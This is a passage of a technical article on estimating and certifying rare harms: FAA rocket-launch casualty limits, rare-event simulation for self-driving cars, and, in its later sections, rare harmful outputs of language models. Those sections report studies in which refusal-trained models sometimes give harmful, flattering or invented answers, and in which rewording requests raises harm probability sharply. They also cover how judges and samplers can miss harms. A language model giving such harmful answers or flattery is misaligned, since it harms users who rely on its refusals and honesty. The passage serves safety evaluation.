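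The operator can still launch if it can abort the flight, for example by cutting the engines or destroying the rocket before it reaches people. The threshold is strict compared with aviation. Accident records for small aircraft from 1982 to 2019 in the FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024) show about 0.01 deaths on the ground per fatal accident, and 117 of the 12,644 accidents killed someone on the ground.

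An operator can also avoid the threshold by demonstrating that its vehicle is reliable enough. In the FAA's example, showing a failure rate below eight in a million with 50% confidence takes 87,000 flights without a failure. The zero-harm rule gives the same number with δ = 50%. At the 1% error used for the grid, the operator would need about 576,000 flights without a failure.

For the conditional test, the FAA recommends at least 300 simulated failures of each kind, normally for each second of flight, and 75% confidence that the result is below the threshold. Under its procedure, the operator first counts the simulated failures with more than 0.00001 expected casualties. If they make up less than 0.3% of the sample, the vehicle passes. Otherwise, the operator needs at least 30 such failures before calculating a cautious upper bound, because a few large values sometimes dominate the average.

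An operator repeats the test for every kind of failure and every second of flight, at a confidence level of only 75%. The operator can do without the other protections in a phase of flight only if every result passes, so the chance of wrongly passing a dangerous vehicle does not rise above 25%, even without a correction for the number of tests.

The shortcut for samples with few harmful results is less reassuring. With 300 simulations, it requires that none exceed 0.00001. Suppose one failure in 500 sends the rocket into a crowd and harms ten people on average. The conditional figure is then at least 0.02, twenty times the threshold, but there is about a 55% chance that none of the 300 simulations hits the crowd. The FAA warns that operators may need more simulations, and it allows them to combine neighbouring seconds when the results are stable. In its example, they could combine 170 seconds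 to get 51,000 simulated failures, about 100 of which would hit the crowd if the danger lasted all 170 seconds.

The conditional figure is also an average, so a value of 0.004 could mean one casualty in every 250 failures, or 400 casualties in one failure out of 100,000. The FAA suggests a risk profile as an alternative. It gives the probability of at least one casualty, at least two, and so on. These probabilities add up to the expected number of casualties.

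The break-up of the space shuttle Columbia over Texas in 2003 shows what a profile adds. Searchers recovered about 90,000 pieces of debris, but nobody on the ground reported an injury. Wilde describes a study for the accident investigators that estimated a 0.13 chance of at least one casualty from the recovered debris, and an expected number of casualties of 0.14. The two figures are close because the debris fell on a thinly populated area, where two or more casualties were about a tenth as likely as one or more. If the shuttle had come down one orbit later and scattered its debris over Houston, the chance of at least one casualty would have been between 0.89 and 0.98, and three or more casualties would have been a serious possibility.

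### Proposals to change the limits

In March 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that all launch and re-entry licensing would now come under Part 450, the regulations that contain these limits. The same month, the Launch and Reentry License Requirements Improvement Aerospace Rulemaking Committee's *Recommendation Report* (2026) urged the agency to keep the limits under review and consider raising them. The committee, which brought together industry and government, objected that the limits are more than 15 years old and that operators must now count risks to ships far from the launch site toward the same allowance.

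Raising the collective limit without changing the individual limit would make the individual limit more important. If the collective limit were raised to 0.001 expected casualties, 1,000 people could each face the maximum individual risk before the total risk reached the collective limit.

The FAA suggested a different approach to the committee, a yearly risk budget for the whole industry, with each mission's limit depending on what the rocket can do, such as how much it can carry to orbit. The size of the budget would reflect the industry's value to the country compared with other forms of transport. A yearly budget would address a weakness of the present system, in which the total permitted risk grows with every launch. But it would let a more capable rocket expose the public to more risk. The committee did not agree unanimously on any approach.

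The committee was more definite about high-consequence events. It wants the FAA to exempt re-entry vehicles from the conditional threshold now and later replace the threshold with a requirement that events causing multiple casualties be "extremely remote". A capsule returning from orbit often has to pass over populated land, and destroying it would only scatter the debris. The threshold doesn't account for reliability, so even a very reliable capsule can fail to meet it.

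The objection is convincing for vehicles that can't use an abort system. For other rockets, the proposed wording would make the test depend again on the failure probability, which is the number operators know least well. Wilde lists avoiding that uncertainty as an advantage of the conditional test. The committee also recommends that safety analyses account only for "reasonably likely" sources of uncertainty, instead of all known sources as the regulation now requires. An unlikely source can still add a lot to the total risk if it could result in an impact on a crowded stadium.

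In July 2026, the FAA proposed a rule that would let it waive environmental licensing requirements it considers unnecessary (*LIFTOFF*, 2026). Walsh reports that the requirements protecting public safety would remain.

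## Self-driving cars: simulating crashes too rare to wait for

The developer of a self-driving car can collect safety evidence without a world model by driving the car and counting its crashes, but this takes a lot of driving. By the zero-harm rule, showing with 95% confidence that a car fails less than once per million miles takes three million miles without a failure. Fatal crashes are much rarer than that, so showing that a car rarely causes them takes even more miles.

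*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, estimated that self-driving cars would have to be driven hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. The test fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far.

The zero-harm rule explains the lower figure. US drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a self-driving car would have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse than they are. The higher figure comes from testing for a small difference. If the car is only 5% safer than human drivers, a test at the same confidence level needs about 240 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is safer.

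### What driverless mileage shows now

By the end of March 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), its cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes causing any reported injury, regardless of fault. Waymo says the 94% reduction amounts to 47 fewer crashes, which implies about 50 for human drivers over the same distance and three for its own cars.

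Three crashes are enough for a firm conclusion, because a Clopper–Pearson bound at 99% confidence puts the expected number for that distance at no more than ten, still 80% below the human figure. The comparison treats the human figure as exact, although it is an estimate for comparable streets. After an earlier update, the transport journalist Andrew Hawkins reported that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete.

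For deaths alone, 220 million miles are still too few. Even if none of Waymo's crashes had been fatal, that distance would only show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.4 per 100 million miles, which is not clearly better than the average driver. The data also come only after the public has been exposed to the risk, and they cover a series of software versions. A verifier that wants an answer before the car goes on the road has to simulate its driving.

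### The cost of plain simulation

Suppose the verifier wants to measure a crash probability p, not just show that it is below some limit. In n simulated trips it expects np crashes. When crashes are rare, that count typically varies by about √(np), which is a fraction 1/√(np) of the expected number. For a typical relative error of r, the verifier therefore needs

n ≈ 1 / (p r²)

runs. An error of 10% takes about 100 crashes, however rare they are. That means 100 million runs for a probability of one in a million, and 100 billion for one in a billion. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule for engineers who test expensive computer models.

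The estimate will still be off by more than 10% about a third of the time. Keeping it within 10% with 99% probability takes 6.6 times as many runs, or 660 million for a probability of one in a million. The zero-harm rule needs only 4.6 million runs at the same limit and confidence level, because it doesn't measure how far below the limit the probability is.

### Making crashes common

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by simulating dangerous conditions much more often than they occur, then correcting for the higher frequency. The true probability of a trip x is P(x), where x includes everything the other drivers do.

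1. The verifier chooses a sampling distribution q(x) that makes crashes common.
2. It simulates n trips from q and gives each trip the weight w(x) = P(x)/q(x). A trip that is a thousand times too common under q has a weight of one thousandth.
3. It adds up the weights of the trips that crashed and divides by n.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions. Each crashing trip turns up with probability q(x) and then contributes P(x)/q(x), so its average contribution is P(x). Adding these up over all crashing trips gives p. As *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) notes, this requires q to cover every trip that could crash. If q gives some of them zero probability, they are never sampled, and weighting the other trips can't correct for their absence.

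Suppose a car crashes only if another driver cuts in sharply and then brakes hard. Each event happens on one trip in 1,000, independently, so the crash probability is one in a million. The verifier instead simulates trips in which each event happens half the time. A quarter of these trips end in a crash, and each crash has a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or 0.000004. In 1,000 trips there will be about 250 crashes, so the estimated crash probability will be about 250 × 0.000004 / 1,000, or one in a million. The typical error of this estimate is 5.5%. A typical error of 10% would require only 300 trips, compared with 100 million in plain simulation.

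The verifier could do better by making the other driver cut in and brake on every trip. Every trip would then crash with a weight of exactly one in a million, and a single run would give the right answer. In general, the ideal sampling distribution is the true distribution of trips given that a crash occurs. Every weight then equals p, so the estimate has no error. Nobody can use this distribution directly, because calculating it requires knowing p, but methods for choosing q are designed to approximate it.

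### Tests of driving software

A simulated drive involves thousands of small decisions by many drivers, and the drive's weight is the product of one ratio per decision. If the sampler changed every decision, the weights would vary wildly. The best-known solution is in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), where Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose which nearby car should do something dangerous, when, and with what probability, while all the other traffic drove naturally. Almost every moment of driving is uneventful and gives the network nothing to learn from, so the team removed those moments from the training data, which discarded 99.3% of the time steps in one comparison.

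Their basic experiment simulated a car driving 400 metres on a two-lane highway. Plain simulation needed 190 million tests to narrow the margin of error to 30% either side of the estimate. Their method needed 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. The 190 million figure agrees with the formula for the number of tests needed if the margin is a 90% confidence interval.

Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the trained environment as in normal traffic, but the speed-up was only about a tenth as large because some crashes had much larger weights than others. Feng and colleagues report speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times across their experiments, which included a real car on test tracks reacting to simulated traffic.

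A newer version of the method, described in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), picks out the most dangerous car at each moment. It scores every possible manoeuvre by multiplying how often human drivers make it by the estimated chance that it would cause a crash. It then makes that car's high-scoring manoeuvres more likely and leaves the other cars' behaviour unchanged.

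In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test town. About 3,500 laps took 936 hours. They estimated a crash rate of three per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times that of human drivers.

Liu and colleagues don't give a speed-up, but one would matter little for software this unsafe, because plain simulation would measure its crash rate to within 10% in about 33,000 miles. For a car as safe as the average human driver, the same precision would take 33 million miles. The test gave the software the true positions of other road users, so it did not count crashes caused by failing to detect them.

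All these results depend on the simulated traffic, because importance sampling speeds up the estimate but doesn't correct errors in the simulation. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. However, the method adjusts the rates of simulated human errors until the crashes resemble real statistics, which partly explains the close agreement. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) shows how much the choice of driver model can matter. A model in which drivers' random variations followed a bell curve significantly underestimated the crash rate, while one that allowed more extreme behaviour came close to the real rate.

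### Estimates that are too low and look accurate

A fast estimate can also be wrong about the model it came from. We can see this by adding a second danger to the example of the driver who cuts in and brakes. On two trips in a million, a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, and the car crashes whatever the other driver does. The true crash probability is now three in a million. The verifier doesn't know about this danger, so its sampling distribution leaves pedestrians at their natural rate.

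In 99.8% of batches of 1,000 trips, no pedestrian steps out, and the estimate is about one in a million, a third of the true value. The verifier would normally judge the estimate's accuracy from how much the weighted results vary, but that calculation still gives an error of 5.5%.

The estimate is still unbiased, because rare, huge overestimates balance the usual underestimates. In about one batch in 2,000, the pedestrian steps out on a trip where the other driver does nothing wrong. Such a trip is four times as likely in reality as in the simulation, so it has a weight of 4 and raises the estimate to about 4,000 in a million. A verifier that runs only one batch will almost certainly get an underestimate.

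Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that this can happen even in a very simple case. Suppose a quantity follows the standard normal distribution, and values above 5 or below −4.5 are failures. A sampler centred on 5 draws from the upper region but almost never from the lower one, which is about 12 times as likely. The estimated failure probability is then 0.3 in a million, when the true value is 3.7 in a million. The estimate settles on the probability of the upper region alone, with a small apparent error.

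They also found it in common methods for choosing a sampling distribution automatically. The cross-entropy method starts with an easier version of the problem, fits q to the failures it finds and gradually moves to the rare event. In a two-dimensional test with two main failure regions, a simple version gave about half the true probability, often with an apparent error below 5%. Splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of less rare stages, gave estimates 30–40% too low. A cross-entropy version flexible enough to cover both regions did well, but the user has to know that flexibility is needed. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes a problem with three failure regions and warns that adaptive methods can easily overlook one of them.

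A simulated environment can underestimate the crash rate even when crashes become much more common during training. This happened when Feng and colleagues trained their network only on data from its own current behaviour. They avoided it by collecting the data with a separate, fixed policy.

The Mcity method has a similar weak point. It judges which manoeuvres are dangerous by using a model of a human driver in place of the car under test. If the car's software fails in a situation that any person would handle easily, the sampler won't make that situation more common, so it will appear in the simulation only at about its natural rate.

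### Upper bounds without knowing where failures are

A certificate needs an upper bound that the true probability rarely exceeds, even if the sampler has missed something. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive one by mixing two distributions. A share α of the runs comes from a distribution aimed at likely failures, and the rest from the original one. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), which rules out the enormous weights that a missed region could otherwise produce. If A is the average of the weighted results and V their sample variance, the true probability is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

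A + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)(1 − α)).

The last term allows for failures that the sampler hasn't seen. With a limit of one in a million and δ = 1%, it requires more than 12 million runs, even if none of them shows harm. The zero-harm rule requires 4.6 million runs without importance sampling.

The bound is more useful when failures are less rare. Dietrich and colleagues tested it on a small drone that had to stay within a range of heights and failed about 1.37% of the time. A million runs gave an upper bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from the same number of plain simulations.

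Importance sampling cannot beat the zero-harm rule without some knowledge of where failures can occur, no matter which formula it uses. Everything that might happen in a run can be divided into a million equally likely slices. Whatever sampling distribution the verifier chooses, its probabilities add up to one, so at least one slice has a probability of no more than one in a million. If every failure is in that slice, importance sampling is no more likely to find one than plain simulation is. Ruling out this possibility with 99% confidence takes at least 4.6 million independent runs.

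### Bounds that assume something about crashes

Arief and colleagues get below that number by assuming that any condition more extreme than one that causes a crash also causes a crash. If a car crashes when the driver ahead brakes at a certain strength and distance, it must also crash when that driver brakes harder or is closer. One safe run then proves that all milder conditions are safe too. Their method uses this as follows:

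1. The verifier runs a first set of simulations, using any method that produces plenty of crashes, and records which conditions were safe.
2. It marks as safe everything milder in every respect than some safe run, and treats all other conditions as crashes. This enlarged crash region must contain every real crash.
3. It finds the most likely points in each part of the region and builds a sampling distribution around all of them, so that no part is missed.
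4. It estimates the probability of the enlarged region by importance sampling.

The enlarged region is at least as likely as a real crash, so any systematic error overstates the crash probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is no more than a chosen percentage below the true crash probability. In theory, the number of runs needed grows only with a power of ln(1/p), compared with 1/p for plain simulation.

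After step 2, the region's boundary is a staircase with too many corners. Covering them took 5,644 points in a driving test. Arief and colleagues reduced this to 42 points by using a neural network to draw a smoother boundary just outside the staircase. With a poor network, the bound is looser but still valid.

In the driving test, one car followed another for 60 seconds while the leader changed its throttle at random every four seconds. The method needed 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds to check whether the crash probability was below one in 100 million. Arief and colleagues estimated that plain simulation would take 3.7 months, about 24,000 times as long. Their plain simulations never produced a crash, so they had no direct measurement to compare with the bound. In a separate test on a random walk, the bound was up to 2.5 times the true value.

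The assumption about extreme conditions is reasonable for one car following another, although Arief and colleagues describe this case only as close to meeting it. Their support is a set of plots that each show a few conditions at a time. The assumption is much less plausible in a town, where a slow pedestrian can be more dangerous than a fast one because the slow one is in the road for longer. Liu and colleagues found a fault that made the software stop the car suddenly in a roundabout, but only when another car was in one particular position relative to it. Moving the other car slightly either way would have hidden the fault, so a safe run with that car closer would not have ruled it out. The developers fixed the fault when told of it.

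The method also requires knowing the distribution of the inputs, and its proof assumes that extreme inputs become rare very quickly, as they do under a bell curve. The 2025 comparison of driver models suggests that extremes in human driving don't become rare that quickly, and the theorem doesn't cover inputs that strictly follow a power law.

In another part of their assessment, Liu and colleagues test 14 driving skills separately and make a different assumption. If the car passes a test case, they treat its chance of failing similar cases as zero, and they count a smaller range of cases as similar when the situation is more dangerous. This lets them certify the response to a car cutting in, at 95% confidence, from 36 test cases run three times each. Without that assumption, 108 independent runs with no crash would only show that the failure rate on those kinds of cases was below about 2.7%.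 Autoware.Universe passed six of the 14 skills. The roundabout fault shows why passing similar cases might not be enough.

### Dividing the error allowance

Certifying many limits at once with importance sampling can cost far more than the 4.5-fold increase for the grid. Arief and colleagues give a general condition for keeping the relative error within r with probability at least 1 − δ:

n ≥ R / (δ r²),

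where R is the variance of a single weighted result divided by p². Here δ is not inside a logarithm. If a verifier used this condition and divided δ among ten million people, it would need ten million times as many runs.

The condition is so demanding because it uses only the variance, which doesn't rule out an occasional huge weight. A standard remedy is to split the runs into separate batches and take the median of their estimates. Suppose each batch is large enough that its estimate is off by more than 10% at most one time in ten. The median can be that far off only if at least half of the estimates are. With five batches the chance of this is below 1%, and with 35 it is below one in a billion, so the union bound requires seven times as many runs.

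The verifier still needs an upper limit on R to choose the batch size, and it can't safely estimate R from the simulations. In the pedestrian example, an estimate from 1,000 trips would usually be about 3, when the true value is close to a million. If the verifier used that estimate to choose the batch size, all 35 batches would probably miss the pedestrian, and their median would be a third of the true probability.

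## Language models: estimating rare harmful outputs

A developer can draw answers from the same language model that the public will use, whereas a traffic simulator only approximates real drivers. The model writes one token at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token, so the verifier also knows the exact probability of each answer drawn. The verifier still has to judge which answers are harmful and guess what people will ask.

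A per-person limit could cap the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to one person's request. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a fault that occurs in one in a million messages would appear about 2,500 times a day.

Much of the recent research builds on two papers. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), Wu and Hilton estimate how often a random input makes a model output a particular token. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues use a small set of requests to forecast the worst behaviour in a much larger set.

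### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Most safety tests sample only one or a few answers to each question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from each of five models. The developers had trained all five models to refuse such requests, and the requests contained no tricks for getting round a refusal. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1, and answers scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

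| Model | Requests with a harmful first answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of requests with a harmful answer rose from about 5 to about 232. The two columns differ in sampling method as well as in the number of attempts. The model always picked the most likely next token for the first answer, while the 10,000 answers came from ordinary random sampling.

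Getting 10,000 harmless answers to a request is weak evidence that the probability of harm is below one in a million. Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answer to about 257 of the 313 requests. For any one of these, the zero-harm rule gives an upper bound on the probability of harm of about 1 in 2,170, with 99% confidence. If the verifier divides the 1% error allowance among all 313 requests, the bound weakens to about 1 in 970.

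Different requests also need separate runs, because an answer to Ana's request is a trial only for Ana, whereas one simulated run of the grid is a trial for all ten million people. If ten million people each asked something different, certifying a limit of one in a million for all of them would take 20.7 million answers per person, or 207 trillion in total. At 2.5 billion answers a day, ChatGPT would take about 227 years to write that many.

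### Sampling from an altered model

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of answers needed. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that refuses less often, then estimate the original model's probability of harm by weighting each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original to its probability under the copy. A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers, but the weights vary more because the copy writes less like the original. They therefore compare many altered versions on 10% of the requests and use the most promising one for all the requests.

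With 1,000 answers per request, importance sampling gave estimates that mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. Across the tests, it matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It also worked on harmless but leading questions, where the faults were flattery and invented facts. The reduction in the number of answers needed was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

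These comparisons can't test the smallest estimates. Angell and colleagues left out requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary samples, yet some of their estimates are far below 1 in 10,000. For one request, they estimated Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer at 5 in a trillion, which is too small to confirm by plain sampling.

Errors by the judge can also dominate the estimate. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model will appear to have a harm probability of 1 in 10,000. If it never detects some kind of harm, the estimate will omit that harm however many answers the verifier draws.

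A larger problem for per-person limits is that people word their requests differently. Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from just under one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewording. A certificate for the original wording could therefore be correct and still not protect someone who worded the request differently.

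They also accurately predicted the highest harm probability among the reworded requests by testing 30% of them and forecasting for the rest. This builds on Jones and colleagues' forecasting method, which used the probability of one fixed, handwritten answer as a stand-in for the probability of harm. Such a forecast depends on future requests resembling the tested ones, and it can't identify whose request will be dangerous.

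### Splitting a rare event into stages

Splitting doesn't need an altered model. It needs a score that shows how close a run has come to causing harm. Suppose the grid action has a one-in-a-million chance of cutting off the ventilator user for long enough to exhaust her batteries. The verifier could estimate this probability as follows:

1. It simulates 5,400 runs and records how long she is without power in each.
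2. It finds the outage length that only the worst tenth of runs reach, discards the other runs and copies the survivors until there are 5,400 again.
3. It makes many small random changes to each copy, for example to the weather, and undoes any change that brings the outage below the cut-off. The rules for accepting changes keep the copies representative of all runs beyond the cut-off.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with longer and longer outages until the runs reach the harmful length, then multiplies together the fractions that survived each stage.

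If a tenth survive each time, six stages give 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With k stages, a surviving fraction s and m runs per stage, the typical relative error is about

√(k(1 − s) / (s m)),

provided that the small changes make the copies independent. In this example it is 10%. Plain simulation needs 100 million runs for the same accuracy.

The six stages use only 32,400 runs, but each small change in step 3 may require a new simulation. With 900 changes per copy, the total is about 24 million simulations, so splitting reduces the number needed by a factor of only four. The reduction is much larger for rarer events. A probability of one in a billion takes nine stages of 8,100 runs each and about 58 million simulations, compared with 100 billion for plain simulation.

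The figure of 900 changes comes from *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, in which Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied splitting to Wu and Hilton's problem. They used three small models with one, two and four layers, and target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. The score measures how far the target token is behind the model's top choice. Replacing one token can alter the whole meaning of a text, so they instead make small changes to the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes the next token.

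Parulekar and Liu introduce another approximation by fitting a probability distribution to 65,536 sets of real activations and running the splitting on that distribution. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how well the distribution fits far out in the tail. In a check on the hardest type of input, a bell curve gave estimates at least 1,000 times too low for 11 of 12 tokens. Their preferred distribution, which allows more extreme values, underestimated by that much for one of the 12.

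The reference values are uncertain too. They come from 4.3 billion random inputs, so a one-in-a-billion event would occur only about four times. The typical relative error at that probability is 48%.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a staged method that doesn't need access to a model's internals. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate the probability of answers that use excessive computing resources. However, this probability is for an artificial distribution of prompts that they built with another language model, and people's real requests may be very different.

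### Why some estimates are zero

In Parulekar and Liu's tests, the older importance-sampling methods often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as exactly zero. These methods search for inputs that produce the target token and weight the ones they find, so the estimate is zero when the search finds none.

Plain sampling with 14,336 answers also gives an estimate of zero about 84% of the time for an event with a probability of 1 in 80,000. Liu and colleagues compared more advanced methods at this probability and sample size, using a small model that writes children's stories and counting toxic stories as the rare event. Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate of zero in about 11% of attempts.

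Liu and colleagues' own method is closely related to splitting. It copies unfinished stories that seem likely to turn toxic, drops some of the others and adjusts the weights to compensate. Its better versions estimated zero in 3–9% of attempts, compared with 91% when it grouped the unfinished stories at random, without using the score.

If a verifier certifies everyone whose estimate is below the limit, an estimate of zero will pass any limit. Checking the average over many people would not reveal this mistake, because a few large overestimates can balance the zeros. The zero-harm rule avoids it by turning a count of zero into an upper bound that depends on the number of runs.

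### When underestimates cost more

Wu and Hilton also devised a method that never returned zero in these tests. It divides each set of activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. The method tends to overestimate rare probabilities. Parulekar and Liu's splitting method is closer to the truth on average, but its errors vary more from token to token and include some severe underestimates.

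Which method is better depends on how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. If the true probability is q and the estimate is p, one common penalty is

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1.

An estimate 1,000 times too high gets a penalty of 5.9, and one 1,000 times too low gets 992. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, which makes averages useless. Parulekar and Liu replace this with a penalty that stays finite at zero and has a setting for how much more underestimates cost. The table shows the average penalties, where lower is better:

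| Layers in model | Splitting, equal costs | Recombining, equal costs | Splitting, underestimates cost more | Recombining, underestimates cost more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 67 | 670 | 8 |
| 2 | 51 | 54 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| 4 | 28 | 47 | 4,547 | 857 |

When overestimates and underestimates are penalized about equally, splitting does clearly better than recombining for two models and slightly better for the third, although its advantage is less consistent without the least reliable reference values. When underestimates are penalized more, recombining does better for all three.

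For a certificate, underestimates are much worse than overestimates. An overestimate may lead the verifier to refuse a safe person, but only an underestimate can lead it to certify someone over the limit. This favours the recombining method, which tends to overestimate but does not always do so. At these probabilities, an overestimate cannot have a penalty above about 20 in the last column, so the method's averages of 2,017 and 857 must include some severe underestimates. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

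### Proofs that a model is over the limit

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) avoids sampling error by calculating probabilities directly. The possible answers to a request form a tree, with a branch for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the exact chance that the model will follow it. The paper's program explores the branches that look most likely to lead to harm and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. An answer that has become harmful stays harmful whatever follows, so the program can count a whole branch once its beginning is harmful.

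The total is a lower bound on the probability of harm, because any harmful answers the program missed could only increase it. If the total is above the limit, the true probability is too. If the total is below the limit, the true probability could still be anything between the total and 1, since all the unexplored answers might be harmful.

Nazeri and colleagues ran four experiments, each with one request and several settings for how randomly the model chooses its tokens. When they asked Llama-3.2-3B about the best ways to rob a bank, the lower bound on the probability of a harmful response was 1.34 in a million at one setting. If the judge of harm is right, this disproves any claim that the model is within a limit of one in a million for that request and setting. The proof has no sampling error, so a verifier could disprove such claims for millions of people without the union bound.

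At other settings and for other requests, the lower bounds were as low as 4 × 10⁻³⁴, and two were zero. These lower bounds are not evidence of safety. Nazeri and colleagues also calculated Clopper–Pearson upper bounds, which ranged from 3.8% to 28%, from the same amount of generated text. That was enough text for only about 10 to 100 complete answers. For the bank request at the setting with the highest lower bound, the true probability could be anywhere from 1.34 in a million to 10%.

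To certify a limit with a tree, the verifier also has to add up the harmless answers and treat everything unexplored as harmful. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025; since revised) does this for five models and three kinds of harm. A prompt counts as safe if the probability of a violation is at most 10%. For toxic language, Qwen3-4B had the most safe prompts, 142 out of 300, while 54 were risky and 104 remained undecided. On average, about 22% of the probability was still unresolved, even though answers were limited to 32 tokens.

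To certify a limit of one in a million, the verifier would have to leave less than one in a million of the probability unresolved. Suppose a very predictable model never writes anything harmful and chooses between two tokens at each step, with probabilities of 99% and 1%. For 32-token answers, the verifier can account for 90% of the probability by checking the 25 most likely answers, but it must check about 240,000 to leave less than one in a million unresolved. For 500-token answers, it must check more than 10³², and real models choose from tens of thousands of tokens at each step.

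### One sampling distribution for many people

Importance sampling would be most useful for the grid if one set of runs could be used for everybody, as in plain simulation. Angell and colleagues' results are encouraging because a single altered model worked for all their requests, although each request still needed its own 1,000 answers. The harmful answers in their study largely share one cause, the model's failure to refuse.

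A sampling distribution built for one kind of harm can miss others. Liu and colleagues tested this by setting up several methods to estimate the probability of very toxic stories, then lowering the threshold so that milder ones counted too. Angell and colleagues' method, without drawing new stories, underestimated the new probability by 58%, and a similar method did so by 61%. Liu and colleagues' own method, which always generates stories with the original model, had errors between 1% and 14%.

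In the grid, Ana might be in danger from a faulty substation and Ben from a fallen power line across town. The obvious solution is to build a tailored distribution for each person and sample from all of them equally often. If qᵢ is the distribution tailored to person i, the mixture is

q = (q₁ + … + q_N) / N.

The accuracy of the estimate for person i depends on its second moment, which is the average of the squared result from one run. It equals the sum of P(x)²/q(x) over every run x that harms that person, where P(x) is the run's true probability. We can compare the mixture with the tailored distribution in three steps:

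1. None of the distributions can be negative, so q(x) is at least qᵢ(x)/N.
2. Each term P(x)²/q(x) is therefore at most N times P(x)²/qᵢ(x), so the mixture's second moment is at most N times that of the tailored distribution.
3. If no other person's distribution ever produces the runs that harm person i, then q(x) is exactly qᵢ(x)/N for those runs, and the second moment is exactly N times as large.

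Suppose each person's risk is p and the tailored distributions are ideal. The second moment is then p² for a tailored distribution, at most Np² for the mixture, and p for plain simulation, where each run gives 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. In the worst case, the mixture therefore needs about Np times as many runs as plain simulation, or ten times as many for ten million people who each have a risk of one in a million.

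The mixture is worse than plain simulation because it makes Ana's harm rarer. If her harm never coincides with anyone else's, it occurs only when the verifier samples from her own distribution, which happens once in ten million runs. In plain simulation, her harm occurs once in a million runs.

This can't happen to everybody in the region. If all ten million people have a risk of one in a million, each run harms ten people on average, so at most a million of them can be people whose harm never coincides with anyone else's. More generally, the mixture makes a run that harms K people K/(Np) times as common as it is in reality. Ana's estimate then needs about as many runs as plain simulation multiplied by the average of 10/K over the runs that harm her:

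| Others harmed in the same run as Ana | Runs for a typical error of 10% |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 billion |
| Ten on average, independently | 100 million |
| 999 | 1 million |
| Everybody | 1 |

Plain simulation needs 100 million runs in every case. The mixture works very well for large accidents, offers no improvement when harms are independent, and performs worst for a person whose danger no one else shares.

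If the verifier draws half of its runs from the original distribution, no one's estimate needs more than about twice as many runs as plain simulation, and estimates for people in large accidents keep at least half of the benefit. The verifier can also build a mixture for only the people who seem most at risk. For 10,000 ventilator users at a risk of one in a million, the number of people times the risk (Np) is 0.01, so even the worst case needs only a hundredth as many runs as plain simulation.

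The verifier could sample 1,000 separate answers to each of ten million requests from one altered language model. That comes to ten billion answers, or about four days of ChatGPT's traffic, compared with 227 years for the zero-harm rule. But this would produce only estimates, with no upper bound for anyone.
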